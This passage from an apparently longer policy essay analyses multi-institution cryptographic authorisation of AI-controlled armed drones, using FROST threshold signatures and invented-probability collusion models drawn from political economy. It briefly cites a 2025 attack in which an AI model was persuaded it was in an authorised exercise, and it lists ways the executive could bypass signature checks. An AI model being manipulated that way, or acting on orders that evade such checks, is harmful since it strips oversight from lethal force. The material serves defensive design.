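A threshold signature combines the work of several people into one signature without ever reassembling the key. The best-known design is FROST, which Connolly, Komlo and colleagues (2024), in *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures*, specify. The document is also known as RFC 9591. It takes two rounds:

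1. Each signer's device picks fresh random numbers and sends a coordinator public commitments to them. The commitments fix the numbers without revealing them.
2. The coordinator sends out the order and everyone's commitments. Each device returns a partial signature, and the coordinator adds these up.

The first two judges can illustrate the second round. Suppose that 3 is now the judiciary's signing key, that r₁ and r₂ are the judges' random numbers, and that c is a number their devices compute from the order and the commitments. Each judge multiplies their share by its weight and by c, then adds their random number to hide the result. The coordinator adds the two partial signatures:

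(r₁ + 18c) + (r₂ − 15c) = (r₁ + r₂) + 3c.

Someone who held the whole key would have produced the same kind of number, but in this case no device ever contained the 3. Changing the order changes c, so a signature on one order fails on another. (The real protocol gives each signer two random numbers per signature. A device must never reuse them, since reuse can expose the key.)

FROST implements a counting rule. The simplest way to use it for a cross-branch rule is to give each institution its own group key and require a signature from each of the four groups.

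| Method | Does one device ever hold a full joint key? | What the approval shows about who approved |
|---|---|---|
| Secret sharing | Yes, whenever signers combine their shares | Nothing |
| Twelve separate signatures | There is no joint key | Which key each approval came from, and so the named signer |
| One threshold signature for the whole pool | Not while signing | Only that enough people signed |
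| One threshold signature for each institution | Not while signing | Which institutions signed, but not which people |

As *FedPoP* (2025) explains, anyone can check a threshold signature without finding out who took part. The coordinator in FROST does know and can keep a log, but the finished signature doesn't prove that the log is right. Hiding the names has some value, because a president can't punish a judge whose vote is secret. But it also helps officials avoid blame, which was Hamilton's objection to shared executive power. For twelve signers, separate signatures are probably better. If retaliation is a serious worry, the government could seal the names for a fixed period.

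Threshold signatures are more useful when a machine can check only one ordinary signature. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) asks for designs whose results are interchangeable with those of ordinary signature systems, so existing equipment could accept them without modification. But the equipment can't distinguish a group's signature from one made by a single person with the full key. If the dealer who created the shares secretly kept the key, the dealer could forge signatures indistinguishable from real ones. The signers can avoid having a dealer by generating the key jointly.

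FROST also has a liveness problem, because a signing attempt fails if any chosen participant stops responding or sends a bad partial signature. The coordinator can identify a bad partial signature and try again without the participant who sent it, and an add-on called ROAST makes the process robust to these failures.

FROST also would not resist a large quantum computer, which matters for weapons that may stay in service for decades. Replacements are in development. By October 2026, NIST, the American standards agency, had received 60 preliminary proposals, including several threshold versions of ML-DSA, a signature standard designed to resist quantum computers. Full specifications and code are still to come. Using twelve separate ML-DSA signatures would require no new threshold method.

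### What a signature must cover

A vague order is dangerous even when the signatures on it are valid. If four institutions sign the words "arm the drones", an officer can use their approval in any city and on any date.

| What the signed text must contain | Example | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact command | Arm these 100 drones, to fire only at an attacker who is shooting at people | An officer substitutes a broader order |
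| Target | The grounds of one courthouse in Denver | An approval for Denver works at the Capitol |
| Time limit | 14:00 to 20:00 on 3 March | Someone keeps the approval for the day of the electoral count |
| System version | A digital fingerprint of the software and the AI model | A contractor replaces the model after the signers have tested it |
| One-time number | Order 4,117, valid once | A commander sends the same order again after the drones have stood down |

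The fingerprint is a short number that a program computes from a file, and in practice any change to the file gives a different number. If each approval applied to only one exact version, an urgent security patch could cancel every approval in force. Signers could instead approve a short list of versions, in line with O'Keefe's suggestion that Congress approve security fixes in advance.

The text should use fixed fields such as coordinates and serial numbers wherever possible. An AI system could interpret "secure the Capitol" as an instruction to protect Congress or to lock it out, and a signature doesn't show which one the signers meant. A separate component can check coordinates without interpreting language.

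Signers also need to know what they are signing. Connolly and colleagues recommend that participants check each message, so that they don't sign whatever a coordinator sends. The check offers little protection if the executive supplies the screen, because the screen could show an order for a rescue flight while the device signs an order to arm. Each institution should therefore use its own devices to display the order and compute the fingerprint.

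Even honest people skip checks when they expect others to do them. In August 2007, an American bomber crew mistakenly flew six nuclear warheads from North Dakota to Louisiana after ground crews, a driver and a navigator all skipped checks that would have revealed the error.

Small orders can also add up to a large one. Burak Oktenli warns in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point that a control that checks each action separately can miss the harm caused by the whole sequence. A commander could move 20 drones at a time towards the Capitol, with no single move large enough to need approval. The component that checks orders therefore has to work out where all the drones would be after each order and apply the rule to that result.

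### Who could bypass the keys

If the president's engineers load new software that obeys orders without signatures, the drones will take off even though the twelve signers' private keys are safe and nobody has forged a signature.

Before the first use, encryption gives somewhat better protection than a signature check, because an engineer can delete the instruction that checks signatures but can't run encrypted arming software without the key. Once the drones have decrypted the software, though, someone may be able to copy it. A careful designer could require a split key to unlock the weapon for a mission and signatures on each dangerous command during the mission.

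Oktenli argues that the component that enforces permission should sit outside the AI model, at the point where the system acts, and should depend on hardware that the system doesn't control. The article cites a 2025 cyberattack on about thirty organisations, in which attackers persuaded an AI model that it was taking part in an authorized exercise. This tactic can't work on a chip that sits between the AI and the weapon's firing circuit and checks signatures. Oktenli also wants the system to abort if authorization doesn't arrive in time.

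The emergency exception for defence against an attack lets orders bypass the keys. Even if an officer can invoke it just by declaring that an attack is under way, the chip should block any order the exception doesn't cover.

The people who run the chip and its surroundings could bypass the rule too, so the designer has to decide which institution controls each component:

| Component | What its controller could do alone | A safer arrangement |
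|---|---|---|
| Signers' keys | Create a key for a judge who doesn't exist | Each institution issues its own keys, and another institution confirms every change to the drones' list |
| Checking software | Remove the check in an update | The executive maintains it, but an update needs the same approvals as a dangerous command |
| Checking chip | Replace it with one that accepts everything | A company that doesn't make the drones supplies it, and inspectors from outside the executive open some drones at random |
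| Clock and location sensors | Revive an expired order, or make Washington look like Louisiana | Two independent sources must agree |
| Reset procedure for lost keys | Issue a complete new set of keys | A reset needs every institution whose keys are still working |

Key issuance deserves the most attention because it is the easiest step to overlook. A government might ask one executive department to issue all twelve keys, since it already has the specialists. That department could then keep copies of the judges' keys, and the four-institution rule would depend on its honesty. If another institution must confirm changes, it could refuse to register a new judge. Letting any one of the other three institutions confirm the change makes this obstruction harder.

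American law limits how much of this control the other branches can hold. Under *Bowsher*, an office that Congress controls probably couldn't veto software updates, and judges are unlikely to supervise engineers. Congress could still require the executive to publish a cryptographic fingerprint of every approved version, let congressional staff compare it with the software on the drones, and end the authority to use any drone whose software doesn't match. These measures would reveal tampering, though they wouldn't prevent it.

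The military also keeps the drones in its hangars, and no key can stop someone with enough time and tools from rebuilding one. But replacing the chips in 1,000 drones would take many technicians, any of whom could refuse or warn Congress. A good design makes tampering slow and labour-intensive, so that a president who wants to bypass the signers needs help from many other people. This protection weakens if robots can do the technicians' work.

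## Estimating how much harder collusion becomes

Cryptographic keys can prove that four people approved an order, but they can't stop those four from agreeing to approve an order they should refuse. Nobody has data on officials colluding over AI commands, so any estimate of how much the cross-branch rule helps has to rest on theory, invented probabilities and evidence about bribery. The rule could help a great deal, but how much depends on how separate the institutions really are and how many people in each have to sign.

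### Buying two houses of a legislature

Buchanan and Tullock (1962) studied a similar problem in *The Bicameral Legislature*, a chapter of their book on constitutions. They asked how a second house changes the number of voters a faction needs to pass laws at everyone else's expense. Their smallest example has nine voters, three each from groups called Labor, Property and Trade. In the House, each group elects one member. In the Senate, each of three districts elects one member, and each district contains one voter from each group. A bill needs two of the three votes in each house.

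Suppose Labor and Property want a law that takes money from Trade. Their two members can pass it in the House. In the Senate they need two members each elected by a Labor voter and a Property voter. If either senator instead depends on a Trade voter, the coalition can pass only laws that benefit all three groups.

The chapter's larger example has 39,601 voters arranged in a square of 199 rows and 199 columns. Each row elects a member of one house, and each column elects a member of the other. A faction needs 100 of the 199 members to control a house, and each of those members needs the votes of 100 of the 199 voters in their district. A faction can therefore control one house with 100 × 100 = 10,000 voters, about a quarter of the electorate.

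In principle, the same 10,000 voters could control both houses if they filled a block of 100 rows by 100 columns. Buchanan and Tullock argued that such a coalition would be almost impossible to hold together, because it would need every member in both houses. If one voter demanded a larger share, the others would have to pay, find two replacements, or drop that voter and 99 others along with a whole row or column. It would be easier to buy support for each house wherever it was cheap. The two groups of 10,000 would then overlap only by chance, with about 2,500 voters in both, and the faction would need about

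10,000 + 10,000 − 2,500 = 17,500 voters.

A faction in a one-house legislature would need that many only if bills required a seven-eighths majority. *Towards a theory of bicameralism* (Grofman, Brunell and Feld, 2011) gives the same sum as fractions of a large electorate: 1/4 + 1/4 − 1/16 = 7/16.

This depends on the two houses representing people differently. If both used the same districts, 10,000 voters could again control both houses, and the second would mostly add delay. Buchanan and Tullock saw "little excuse" for a second house in that case. They noted that real legislatures fall between identical and entirely different representation. American farmers, for example, in effect had a "prefabricated bargain" because they were strong in both chambers.

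For AI commands, the equivalent of a prefabricated bargain is a leader with power over signers in several institutions. If the same party chose the three judges and the three legislators, the two groups resemble two legislative houses elected from the same districts.

The chapter also gives a reason to raise the threshold inside each institution. If both houses required a three-quarters majority, a faction would need just over 24,000 voters, more than half the electorate. Even unanimity in a single house would require only 19,900 voters (199 × 100).

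The theory is about trading votes in public, which is quite different from secretly approving an order. The second house also makes little difference unless a minority cares more about a law than the majority does. Grofman and colleagues noted that the chapter had received almost no empirical follow-up in nearly five decades. The theory gives good reason to think that separate bases of support matter, but it doesn't show how much they matter for twelve signers.

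### A model of the twelve signers

The probabilities in this illustrative model are invented. Suppose each of the twelve signers has a 10 per cent chance of being corrupt, meaning willing to approve an order that the rule exists to prevent. Assume at first that one signer being corrupt doesn't make any other signer more likely to be. Assume also that the plotter knows who is corrupt and asks only them, which is the worst case for the defenders.

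Under the counting rule, the plotter needs at least four corrupt signers among the twelve. The chance of exactly *j* is

C(12, *j*) × 0.1ʲ × 0.9¹²⁻ʲ,

where C(12, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* people from twelve. This gives 28.2 per cent for none, 37.7 for one, 23.0 for two and 8.5 for three. These add up to 97.4 per cent, which leaves a 2.6 per cent chance of a corrupt quorum.

Under the cross-branch rule, the plotter needs at least one corrupt signer in each institution. All three members of an institution are honest with probability 0.9³ = 0.729, so at least one is corrupt with probability 0.271. The chance that all four institutions have at least one corrupt member is 0.271⁴, or 0.54 per cent. So far, the cross-branch rule has cut the risk to about a fifth of its previous level.

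Now add a 5 per cent chance that someone captures each institution whole, independently of the others. An institution can supply a corrupt approval if someone has captured it, or if nobody has but one of its members is corrupt anyway:

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.271 = 0.307.

Raising the unrounded figure to the fourth power gives 0.89 per cent, which is only a little worse than before. The counting rule does much worse:

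| Institutions captured | Chance of this happening | Chance of a corrupt quorum if it does | Contribution |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 81.5% | 2.6% | 2.1% |
| One | 17.1% | 61.3% | 10.5% |
| Two or more | 1.4% | 100% | 1.4% |
| Total | 100% | | 14.0% |

The second row accounts for most of the danger. A plotter who captures one institution gets three of the four signatures, and the chance that at least one of the other nine people is corrupt is 1 − 0.9⁹, or 61.3 per cent.

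These figures make the cross-branch rule about 16 times safer, but that ratio is not a finding, because it depends heavily on the assumed chance that each signer is corrupt. If that chance is 20 per cent, the risk is 33 per cent under the four-of-twelve count and 7.0 per cent under the cross-branch rule, a ratio of about five. If it is 1 per cent, the risks are 2.9 per cent and 0.0037 per cent, a ratio of nearly 800. The direction of the result is much more reliable than its size. The cross-branch rule can't be easier to subvert than the count, because every group that satisfies it also satisfies the count.

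### The weakest person in each institution

Designers could also require more signatures. The next table compares six rules, with the same 10 per cent chance of corruption for each signer. The last column assumes that the president is the plotter and already controls all three executive signers, as in the order to surround the Capitol. The other institutions still have a 5 per cent chance of capture.

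| Rule | Signatures needed | No capture | 5% chance of capturing each institution | Executive already captured |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Any 4 of 12 | 4 | 2.6% | 14.0% | 67% |
| One from each institution | 4 | 0.54% | 0.89% | 2.9% |
| Any 6 of 12 | 6 | 0.054% | 2.4% | 19% |
| Two of three in at least three institutions | 6 | 0.0086% | 0.17% | 1.7% |
| Any 8 of 12 | 8 | 0.00034% | 0.22% | 2.3% |
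| Two of three in every institution | 8 | 0.00006% | 0.0034% | 0.045% |

Requiring any eight signatures is safer than a cross-branch rule that requires one from each institution (0.22 per cent against 0.89), so separate institutions are not enough by themselves. The cross-branch rule performs badly here because any member can sign for an institution, and the plotter needs to find only one corrupt member in each. If each judge has a 10 per cent chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least one is corrupt is 27.1 per cent among three judges and 65 per cent among ten. If any one of 100 legislators could sign for the legislature, the plotter would almost certainly find a corrupt one.

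So adding deputies, which looks like a harmless way to make sure that somebody is available, can make the rule much easier to subvert. An internal threshold fixes this. If two of the three judges have to approve, the chance that enough of them are corrupt is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028.

With the risk of capture included, this becomes 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.028 = 0.0766. All four institutions fail together with probability 0.0766⁴, or 0.0034 per cent, about 260 times less than when one signer is enough. If the rule needs only three of the four institutions, the chance is

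4 × 0.0766³ × 0.9234 + 0.0766⁴ = 0.17 per cent.

The fairest comparison is between rules that need the same number of signatures. With six signatures, the cross-branch rule is about 14 times safer than a rule that only counts signatures, and with eight it is about 60 times safer. Most of the risk in the eight-signature counting rule comes from the possible capture of a whole institution. The rule fails about once in 290,000 times if officials go wrong only as individuals, but about once in 460 if someone might also capture an institution. Requiring more signatures also creates more ways to block a justified order.

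A random draw also stops the plotter from trying one judge after another until one agrees to sign. If a computer picks one of the three judges and the plotter can't influence the choice, the chance of getting a corrupt one falls from 27.1 per cent back to 10. But a refusal has to be final, because if the president can resubmit the order until the draw has produced all three judges, the chance returns to 27.1 per cent.

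Peru offers unusually good evidence that plotters do look for the weakest members. In the 1990s its secret-police chief, Vladimiro Montesinos, ran the country in the name of President Alberto Fujimori. He bribed politicians, judges and broadcasters, and kept receipts and videotapes. *How to Subvert Democracy* (McMillan and Zoido, 2004) used these records to work out how much he had paid in bribes to overcome each check on the government.

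After the 2000 election, Fujimori's party held 51 of the 120 seats in Congress and needed ten more for a majority. Montesinos paid twelve opposition members to switch parties and five to stay in their parties as informants. He could get his majority even if the other 52 opposition members were honest. Buying it cost less than $300,000 a month in total. A single legislator had little bargaining power because Montesinos could bribe someone else instead. The Supreme Court also decided by majority vote, so three of its five judges were enough.

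With television, by contrast, Montesinos had to buy every popular channel, because any one he left alone could expose him. Together they cost more than 3 million dollars a month. This fits Buchanan and Tullock's argument that people whom a coalition can't replace will demand more. But McMillan and Zoido also thought that television was expensive because it could rouse the whole public, and the owners were already richer than judges. The difference in price is therefore only rough evidence of how much being indispensable raises a bribe. Montesinos left one small cable channel unbought, which had only tens of thousands of viewers. In September 2000 it repeatedly broadcast a tape of him bribing a congressman, and the government fell.

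A higher internal threshold would have forced Montesinos to approach people who would have demanded larger bribes or might have reported him. If the government had needed two thirds of Congress, for example, he would have had to find 29 extra votes instead of 10. He might have managed it, but each additional person he approached could have exposed the plot.

### When institutions fall together

The figures so far hold only if capturing one institution doesn't make it easier to capture the next. This is doubtful for the executive and the military, since the president can replace senior officers. Suppose that anyone who captures one of these two always captures the other, and that the chance of capturing both is again 5 per cent.

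Under the rule that requires two of three signers in at least three institutions, a plotter who has captured the pair already has two institutions' approval and needs only the legislature's or the judiciary's. The probability that at least one of those two supplies a corrupt approval is 1 − 0.9234², or 14.7 per cent. Multiplying this by the 5 per cent chance of capture gives 0.74 per cent. The chance of succeeding without capturing the pair adds 0.04 percentage points, for a total of 0.78 per cent, more than four times the earlier figure of 0.17 per cent.

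Requiring approval from all four institutions works better here. The risk also rises under that rule, from 0.0034 to about 0.03 per cent, but the plotter still needs both the legislature and the judiciary. A rule that lets a command proceed without one institution's approval should therefore count the military as part of the executive.

If there is a 5 per cent chance that a single party or movement controls all twelve signers, the risk is at least 5 per cent under any rule that can ever authorize a command. With the earlier risks added, the total is about 5.8 per cent when one signer from each institution must approve, and 5.0 per cent when two of the three in every institution must. The elaborate thresholds in the table therefore make hardly any difference. The designer would do better to find a signer whom the faction doesn't control, such as an opposition leader where the law allows it.

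### Why splitting regulators can make bribes less attractive

Officials who might collude respond to what a bribe is worth, which depends on what other officials might do. Laffont and Martimort (1999) showed in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* that dividing supervision among several self-interested regulators can make it harder for the people they supervise to bribe them. Laffont (2000) explains the mechanism in *Multiregulation and Development* with a model of a regulated company.

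Suppose a water company has low costs but wants the government to think they are high, so that it can collect higher payments. Keeping the secret is worth 1 million dollars to the company. Two tests can each expose it, and each works half the time, independently of the other. If one regulator runs both tests, that person finds evidence three times in four and can sell silence for up to 1 million dollars. To keep the regulator honest, the government has to offer as much for the evidence, at an average cost of

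0.75 × 1,000,000 = 750,000 dollars.

Now give each test to a different regulator. One who finds evidence doesn't know whether the other has found it too. If the other has and reports it, the company has no secret left to protect and won't pay. There is an even chance of this, so the opportunity to sell silence is worth only 500,000 dollars on average, and the government has to offer only that much. Each regulator earns the reward half the time, so the average total cost falls to 500,000 dollars. (These numbers are invented. Laffont uses algebra and also allows for the difficulty of paying a bribe secretly.)

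In effect, each regulator's honesty lowers the price the other can get for dishonesty. The government can pay the whole reward, $1 million in this example, only to a regulator who reports when the other stays silent. The average cost is the same, and neither regulator can safely assume that both will keep quiet.

Something similar could protect an AI command. Suppose the president invents a terrorist threat to justify arming drones over a city. A judge and a legislator's staff each have some chance of discovering the lie. Bribing the judge to ignore the evidence is a poor investment if the legislator may reveal it an hour later. The cross-branch rule makes bribery even less worthwhile, because a plotter who has paid three institutions gets nothing if the fourth refuses.

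In Laffont's model, the gain can be larger when the two regulators tend to find the same evidence. For a given chance that at least one of them learns the truth, the more often their tests agree, the harder it is for either regulator to sell its silence, and if the tests always agree, neither can. This is a reason to let all the signers examine the same raw evidence, such as the original intercepts, and not just the same briefing from the executive.

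The result depends on strong assumptions. It assumes that the regulators do not collude with each other, which Laffont calls the major weakness of this kind of argument. It also assumes that each regulator decides whether to take a bribe before learning what the other has found. If they could coordinate their offers to the company, preventing collusion would cost as much as it does with a single regulator. Laffont also warns that officials who supervise each other can easily trade favours. A judge and a legislator who regularly approve each other's requests might do the same.

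The model is also harder to apply to a coup, because it has an honest government above the regulators that pays for the truth. If the president is offering the bribes, there may be no one left in that role. A reward for exposing a false order would then have to come from a source the president can't cut off, such as a fund a court already controls. The theory therefore supports separating signers and keeping their decisions independent, but it gives little idea of how well this would work against a president.

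### Whether two officials are harder to corrupt than one

At least one laboratory experiment has found evidence against the assumption that colleagues decide independently. In *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, Schikora (2011) tested the common advice that two officials should make sensitive decisions together, using 192 participants at the University of Munich. In each round, a briber could send up to 12 units of money to an official, who received three times the amount sent. An official who accepted could then do the briber a favour worth 16 units. The favour cost the official 4 units and outsiders 24, which came from other participants or from a donation to Doctors without Borders.

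The same people played together for ten rounds. Officials who decided alone completed the corrupt deal 25 per cent of the time. In other sessions, where two officials had to agree, the deals succeeded 47 per cent of the time when each received the full bribe and 42 per cent when they shared it. If each official had independently agreed to a quarter of the deals, both would have agreed about 6 per cent of the time (0.25 × 0.25).

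Officials who disagreed saw each other's choice and chose again, and if they still disagreed they could exchange messages for a minute. They had a real veto but often talked themselves out of using it. Schikora concluded that pairs were better at realising that returning favours would be profitable over ten rounds, and that talk of profit displaced concern for the people who would be harmed.

Schikora's experiment involved only a few euros and no risk of prison, so it doesn't show that two judges would be easier to bribe than one. The officials also decided as a pair, while signers in separate institutions might never meet. Later evidence is mixed. In *Do two bribe less than one?*, Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019) instead required two people on the briber's side to agree, and found no effect in a single round but fewer bribes when the game was repeated. Still, Schikora's result is a decent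 reason to distrust any estimate that multiplies each person's probability of being corrupted when those people decide together.

The model of the twelve signers does exactly that for an internal threshold of two. Suppose that when exactly one of three judges is corrupt, which happens 24.3 per cent of the time, that judge wins over a colleague in half of the cases. The chance of two corrupt approvals from a court that nobody has captured rises from 2.8 per cent to

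0.028 + 0.5 × 0.243 = 0.1495, or about 15 per cent.

If the same thing happens in all four institutions, the risk under the strictest rule in the table rises about 40-fold, from 0.0034 to 0.14 per cent. That is still well below the 0.89 per cent for requiring one signer from each institution, so the internal threshold is worth having. But much of its apparent strength comes from assuming that colleagues don't influence each other.

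Voting rules can make the assumption more realistic. Signers could read the evidence, send the executive written questions, see all the answers, and then vote separately in a single round. Regular rotation would also make it harder to form the kind of relationship that made bribery profitable in the experiment. The drawback of voting separately is that honest signers sometimes need to talk. For example, a judge may not realise that an intercept is fake until a legislator points it out. Letting any signer send new evidence to all the others before the vote would keep most of the benefit of discussion.

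### Whether a few prominent signers are easier to coerce

Some critics will say that a cross-branch rule helps a plotter who uses threats instead of bribes, because it identifies whom to threaten. If only the chief justice can approve commands for the courts, the plotter only has to threaten the chief justice's children, rather than persuade a dozen officials.

This objection doesn't favour the four-of-twelve count, because both rules use the same twelve people. Under the count, the plotter can threaten whichever four are most vulnerable and ignore a brave judge, while the cross-branch rule requires at least one of the three judges to give way. The objection is more serious when a designer replaces three signers in an institution with one famous leader.

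The model allows a rough test of that choice if a signer who gives in to a threat counts as corrupt and nobody has captured the institution. If any one of three ordinary signers can approve a command, a bad approval gets through 27.1 per cent of the time. Requiring two of the three reduces that to 2.8 per cent. If a prominent leader is easier to threaten than an ordinary signer and gives in 20 per cent of the time, relying on the leader is still safer than letting any one of three people sign, but the failure rate is about seven times higher than when two must sign. The objection therefore supports an internal threshold, but gives little reason to return to a simple count.

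Being well known also offers some protection. Baruch Ivcher, the majority owner of Peru's second-largest television channel, later said he had turned down a $19 million bribe. After his channel broadcast investigations of Montesinos in 1997, the government stripped him of his citizenship, which made it illegal for him to own the station, and a compliant judge gave control to the minority shareholders. This led to protests in Lima, criticism from Peru's bishops and a resolution in the US House of Representatives. When the Inter-American Court of Human Rights heard the case, Fujimori withdrew Peru from its jurisdiction.

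Peru's government found it difficult to coerce a famous person, but it succeeded. Judges were much easier to pressure, because by 1997 the government had moved 73 per cent of them into provisional posts from which it could dismiss them. McMillan and Zoido also describe blackmail with films from hidden cameras in a brothel, which probably works at least as well against famous people as against obscure ones. The Peruvian evidence suggests that secure tenure matters more than obscurity. But it comes from one country and is little help in predicting what would happen if armed men arrived at a signer's house.

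In a fast coup, public anger would come too late. If drones can surround the Capitol in 20 minutes, the president only has to keep the signers frightened for that long. Giving each signer a duress code would help. This second code would appear to approve the order but would invalidate it and alert the other institutions. The president could not then be sure that a frightened signer had entered the real code.

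Threats against a whole institution work like capture. If soldiers surround a courthouse with all three judges inside, it matters little whether the rule requires approval from one judge or two. Requiring all three would reduce the court's chance of supplying a corrupt approval only from 7.7 to 5.1 per cent, since nearly all of the remaining risk comes from capture. It would also mean that any one absent judge could block an order. Keeping the judges in different cities would probably help more.

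## Estimating how often justified commands are blocked

Almost every safeguard against collusion also gives someone a new way to block a justified command. The twelve-signer example, again with invented probabilities, can roughly show how often that would happen.

Suppose the government makes a justified request to arm drones against an attacker who is shooting at people. Each institution has a 10 per cent chance of refusing because its members misread the evidence, distrust the president or want something in return. When an institution is willing, each of its three signers has a 90 per cent chance of answering in time. Assume that one institution's refusal doesn't make another's more likely.

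Under the rule that needs one signer from each institution, an institution approves if it is willing and at least one of its signers answers. The probability is

0.9 × (1 − 0.1³) = 0.8991.

All four institutions approve a justified command with probability 0.8991⁴, or 65.3 per cent, so the rule blocks 34.7 per cent of justified commands. Almost all of these are blocked by refusals, since any one of the four institutions can refuse. Even if every signer could always be reached, the rule would still block 34.4 per cent.

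The four-of-twelve rule blocks only 0.45 per cent of justified commands. Even if two institutions refuse, the order goes through if four of the other six signers answer. The next table compares these results with the collusion risks from the earlier model, in which each signer has a 10 per cent chance of being corrupt and each institution has a 5 per cent chance of being captured.

| Rule | Justified commands blocked | Chance of a corrupt quorum | Same, with the executive already captured |
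|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Any 4 of 12 | 0.45% | 14.0% | 67% |
| Any 6 of 12 | 2.9% | 2.4% | 19% |
| Two of three in at least three institutions | 7.9% | 0.17% | 1.7% |
| Any 8 of 12 | 12.1% | 0.22% | 2.3% |
| One from each institution | 34.7% | 0.89% | 2.9% |
| Two of three in every institution | 41.4% | 0.0034% | 0.045% |

Requiring any 8 of 12 approvals is safer than requiring one from each institution, and it blocks about a third as many justified commands. Requiring two of three approvals in at least three institutions (the three-of-four rule) does better than both in every column. So in this model, a designer has no reason to choose the one-from-each rule.

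Choosing among the other rules means weighing the share of justified requests that are blocked against the chance that a plotter could find a quorum. Suppose officials make 100 justified requests for every attempted coup. Moving from any 6 of 12 to the three-of-four rule then blocks 5.0 more justified requests and lowers the plotter's chance by 2.2 percentage points. The change is worthwhile if a successful coup would be more than about 230 times as harmful as blocking one justified request, which seems likely. Requiring all four institutions instead of three is worthwhile only if a coup would be about 20,000 times as harmful, which is much harder to judge.

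### What the ranking depends on

The one-from-each rule does badly mainly because the model assumes that an institution refuses as a body. If each signer instead decides alone, with a 10 per cent chance of refusing and a 10 per cent chance of not answering, each approves with probability 0.81. Requiring one approval from each institution then blocks only 2.7 per cent of justified commands, while requiring any 8 of 12 signers blocks 6.0 per cent. A court can still approve if one judge is willing, so disagreement among judges makes it less likely to block a justified command.

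Colleagues who think alike, who make a count easier to subvert, therefore make a cross-branch rule easier to block.

The safety comparison also depends on how many officials are corrupt. Suppose each signer has a 1 per cent chance of being corrupt instead of 10 per cent. The cross-branch rule, which requires one signer from each institution, then fails about 0.004 per cent of the time, and the rule requiring any 8 of 12 signers fails about 0.05 per cent of the time. In this case the cross-branch rule is safer, though it still blocks more commands when whole institutions refuse. The three-of-four rule and the 8-of-12 rule are about equally safe.

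If the institutions tend to refuse the same requests, the choice of rule matters much less. Suppose that 10 per cent of the time, all four refuse a justified command because they read the same unconvincing report. Every rule in the table then blocks at least 10 per cent of justified commands. The rule requiring one approval from each institution and the rule requiring any 8 of 12 approvals both block 10.4 per cent.

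The three-of-four rule has a more serious problem, because it needs four independent institutions. If the military counts as part of the executive, only three remain, each still needing two of its three signers to approve. Requiring approval from all three institutions would block 33.1 per cent of justified commands. Requiring approval from any two would block only 4.3 per cent, but the chance of a corrupt quorum would be 1.7 per cent, about ten times the figure in the table. The best compromise in the table is therefore available only to a country that can find a fourth independent institution. This is especially hard in the United States, where legislators probably can't sign.

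### Why each extra approval costs more than the last

*Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) studies how organisations should combine the judgements of people who make mistakes. In a hierarchy, every reviewer in turn must approve a proposal. In a polyarchy, one approval is enough, and a proposal that one person rejects can go to another. A hierarchy accepts fewer bad proposals than a polyarchy but rejects more good ones.

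Laffont gives a simple version of the algebra for two reviewers. Let *a* be the chance that a reviewer accepts a bad request, *r* the chance that a reviewer rejects a good one, and *g* the share of requests that are good. *V* is the harm from carrying out a bad request and *W* the benefit of carrying out a good one. Requiring both approvals is better than accepting either when

(1 − *g*) × *a*(1 − *a*) × *V* > *g* × *r*(1 − *r*) × *W*.

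The same inequality also shows when two required approvals are better than a single reviewer. Suppose that reviewers make each kind of mistake 10 per cent of the time and that 1 request in 100 is bad. Extending the calculation to more reviewers gives these results:

| Approvals required | Bad requests accepted | Good requests rejected | How many times *W* must *V* be to justify the latest approval? |
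|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | |
| 2 | 1% | 19% | 99 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 27.1% | 891 |
| 4 | 0.01% | 34.4% | 8,019 |

Each new reviewer stops 90 per cent of the bad requests that the earlier reviewers approved, and rejects 10 per cent of the good ones. Since each review leaves a tenth of the bad requests but nine-tenths of the good ones, the harm from a bad request, relative to the harm from blocking a good one, must be nine times as great to justify each further reviewer.

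Laffont concluded that requiring both approvals is appropriate for questions that can threaten society, such as security, and that requiring only one is appropriate for projects with great potential value and little downside. This supports different rules for different commands. For example, either of two officials might be allowed to launch drones on an unarmed rescue flight, but arming those drones would require approval from both.

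The algebra assumes that reviewers err independently and doesn't explain why they disagree. Political scientists usually start from disagreement. *Decision Making in Political Systems* (Tsebelis, 1995) argues that policy is harder to change when more veto players must agree to the change, when their preferences are further apart, and when the members of each veto player agree more closely with one another.

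How much institutions disagree can matter more than how many of them hold a veto. Suppose no armed drones guard a courthouse, and each institution will accept any number of drones closer to its preferred number than zero is. The president wants 100, so he would accept any number below 200. The generals want 120 and would accept any number below 240, so giving them a veto changes nothing. Giving a veto to legislators who want 20 lowers the limit to just under 40, and giving one to judges who want 5 lowers it to just under 10.

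An institution that shares the president's views causes no gridlock, but it offers little protection against a coup for the same reason. The signers who are most useful against a coup will also block ordinary requests most often.

Some of this gridlock is avoidable. If the president in the example asks for 50 drones, the legislators and judges will refuse, even though all four institutions would accept 8. The executive could instead submit several fixed versions of the request at once, so signers wouldn't need the power to amend it. Each institution would mark the versions it accepts, and the largest version that all four accept would take effect. Signers should judge each version separately, because the president might include a request for 500 drones to make 50 look modest.

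Agreement within an institution affects the estimate for a similar reason. When the judges on a three-member court hold varied opinions, it is more likely that at least one will accept a request and that at least one will refuse it. Approval therefore becomes more likely if any one judge can sign, and less likely if all three must.

Tsebelis later pointed out that every new policy departs from a status quo. Przeworski (2009), in *Neutrality, Supermajority, and Its Institutional Implementations*, objected that rules requiring extra agreement protect the status quo, whatever it is. That is a good reason to choose the status quo deliberately. Deadlock protects the public if the drones stay unarmed until the branches agree to arm them, but it protects whoever controls the drones if a law arms them permanently and requires the same agreement to disarm them.

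### House bills in the Senate

Evidence about mistaken refusals is scarce because nobody keeps a list of them. Iaryczower, Katz and Saiegh (2012), in *Voting in the Bicameral Congress*, tried to infer them from votes. They tracked what happened in the Senate to bills that the House of Representatives passed by recorded vote between 1991 and 2006.

The Senate almost always passed unamended bills that reached a final vote. Only one in 77 failed in recorded votes and one in 432 in voice votes. The Senate stopped bills mostly by never voting on them. Of the bills it didn't take up, 481 never left committee, 200 reached the calendar but got no vote, 75 got no action, and 10 failed a vote to end a filibuster, the tactic of blocking a vote by prolonging debate.

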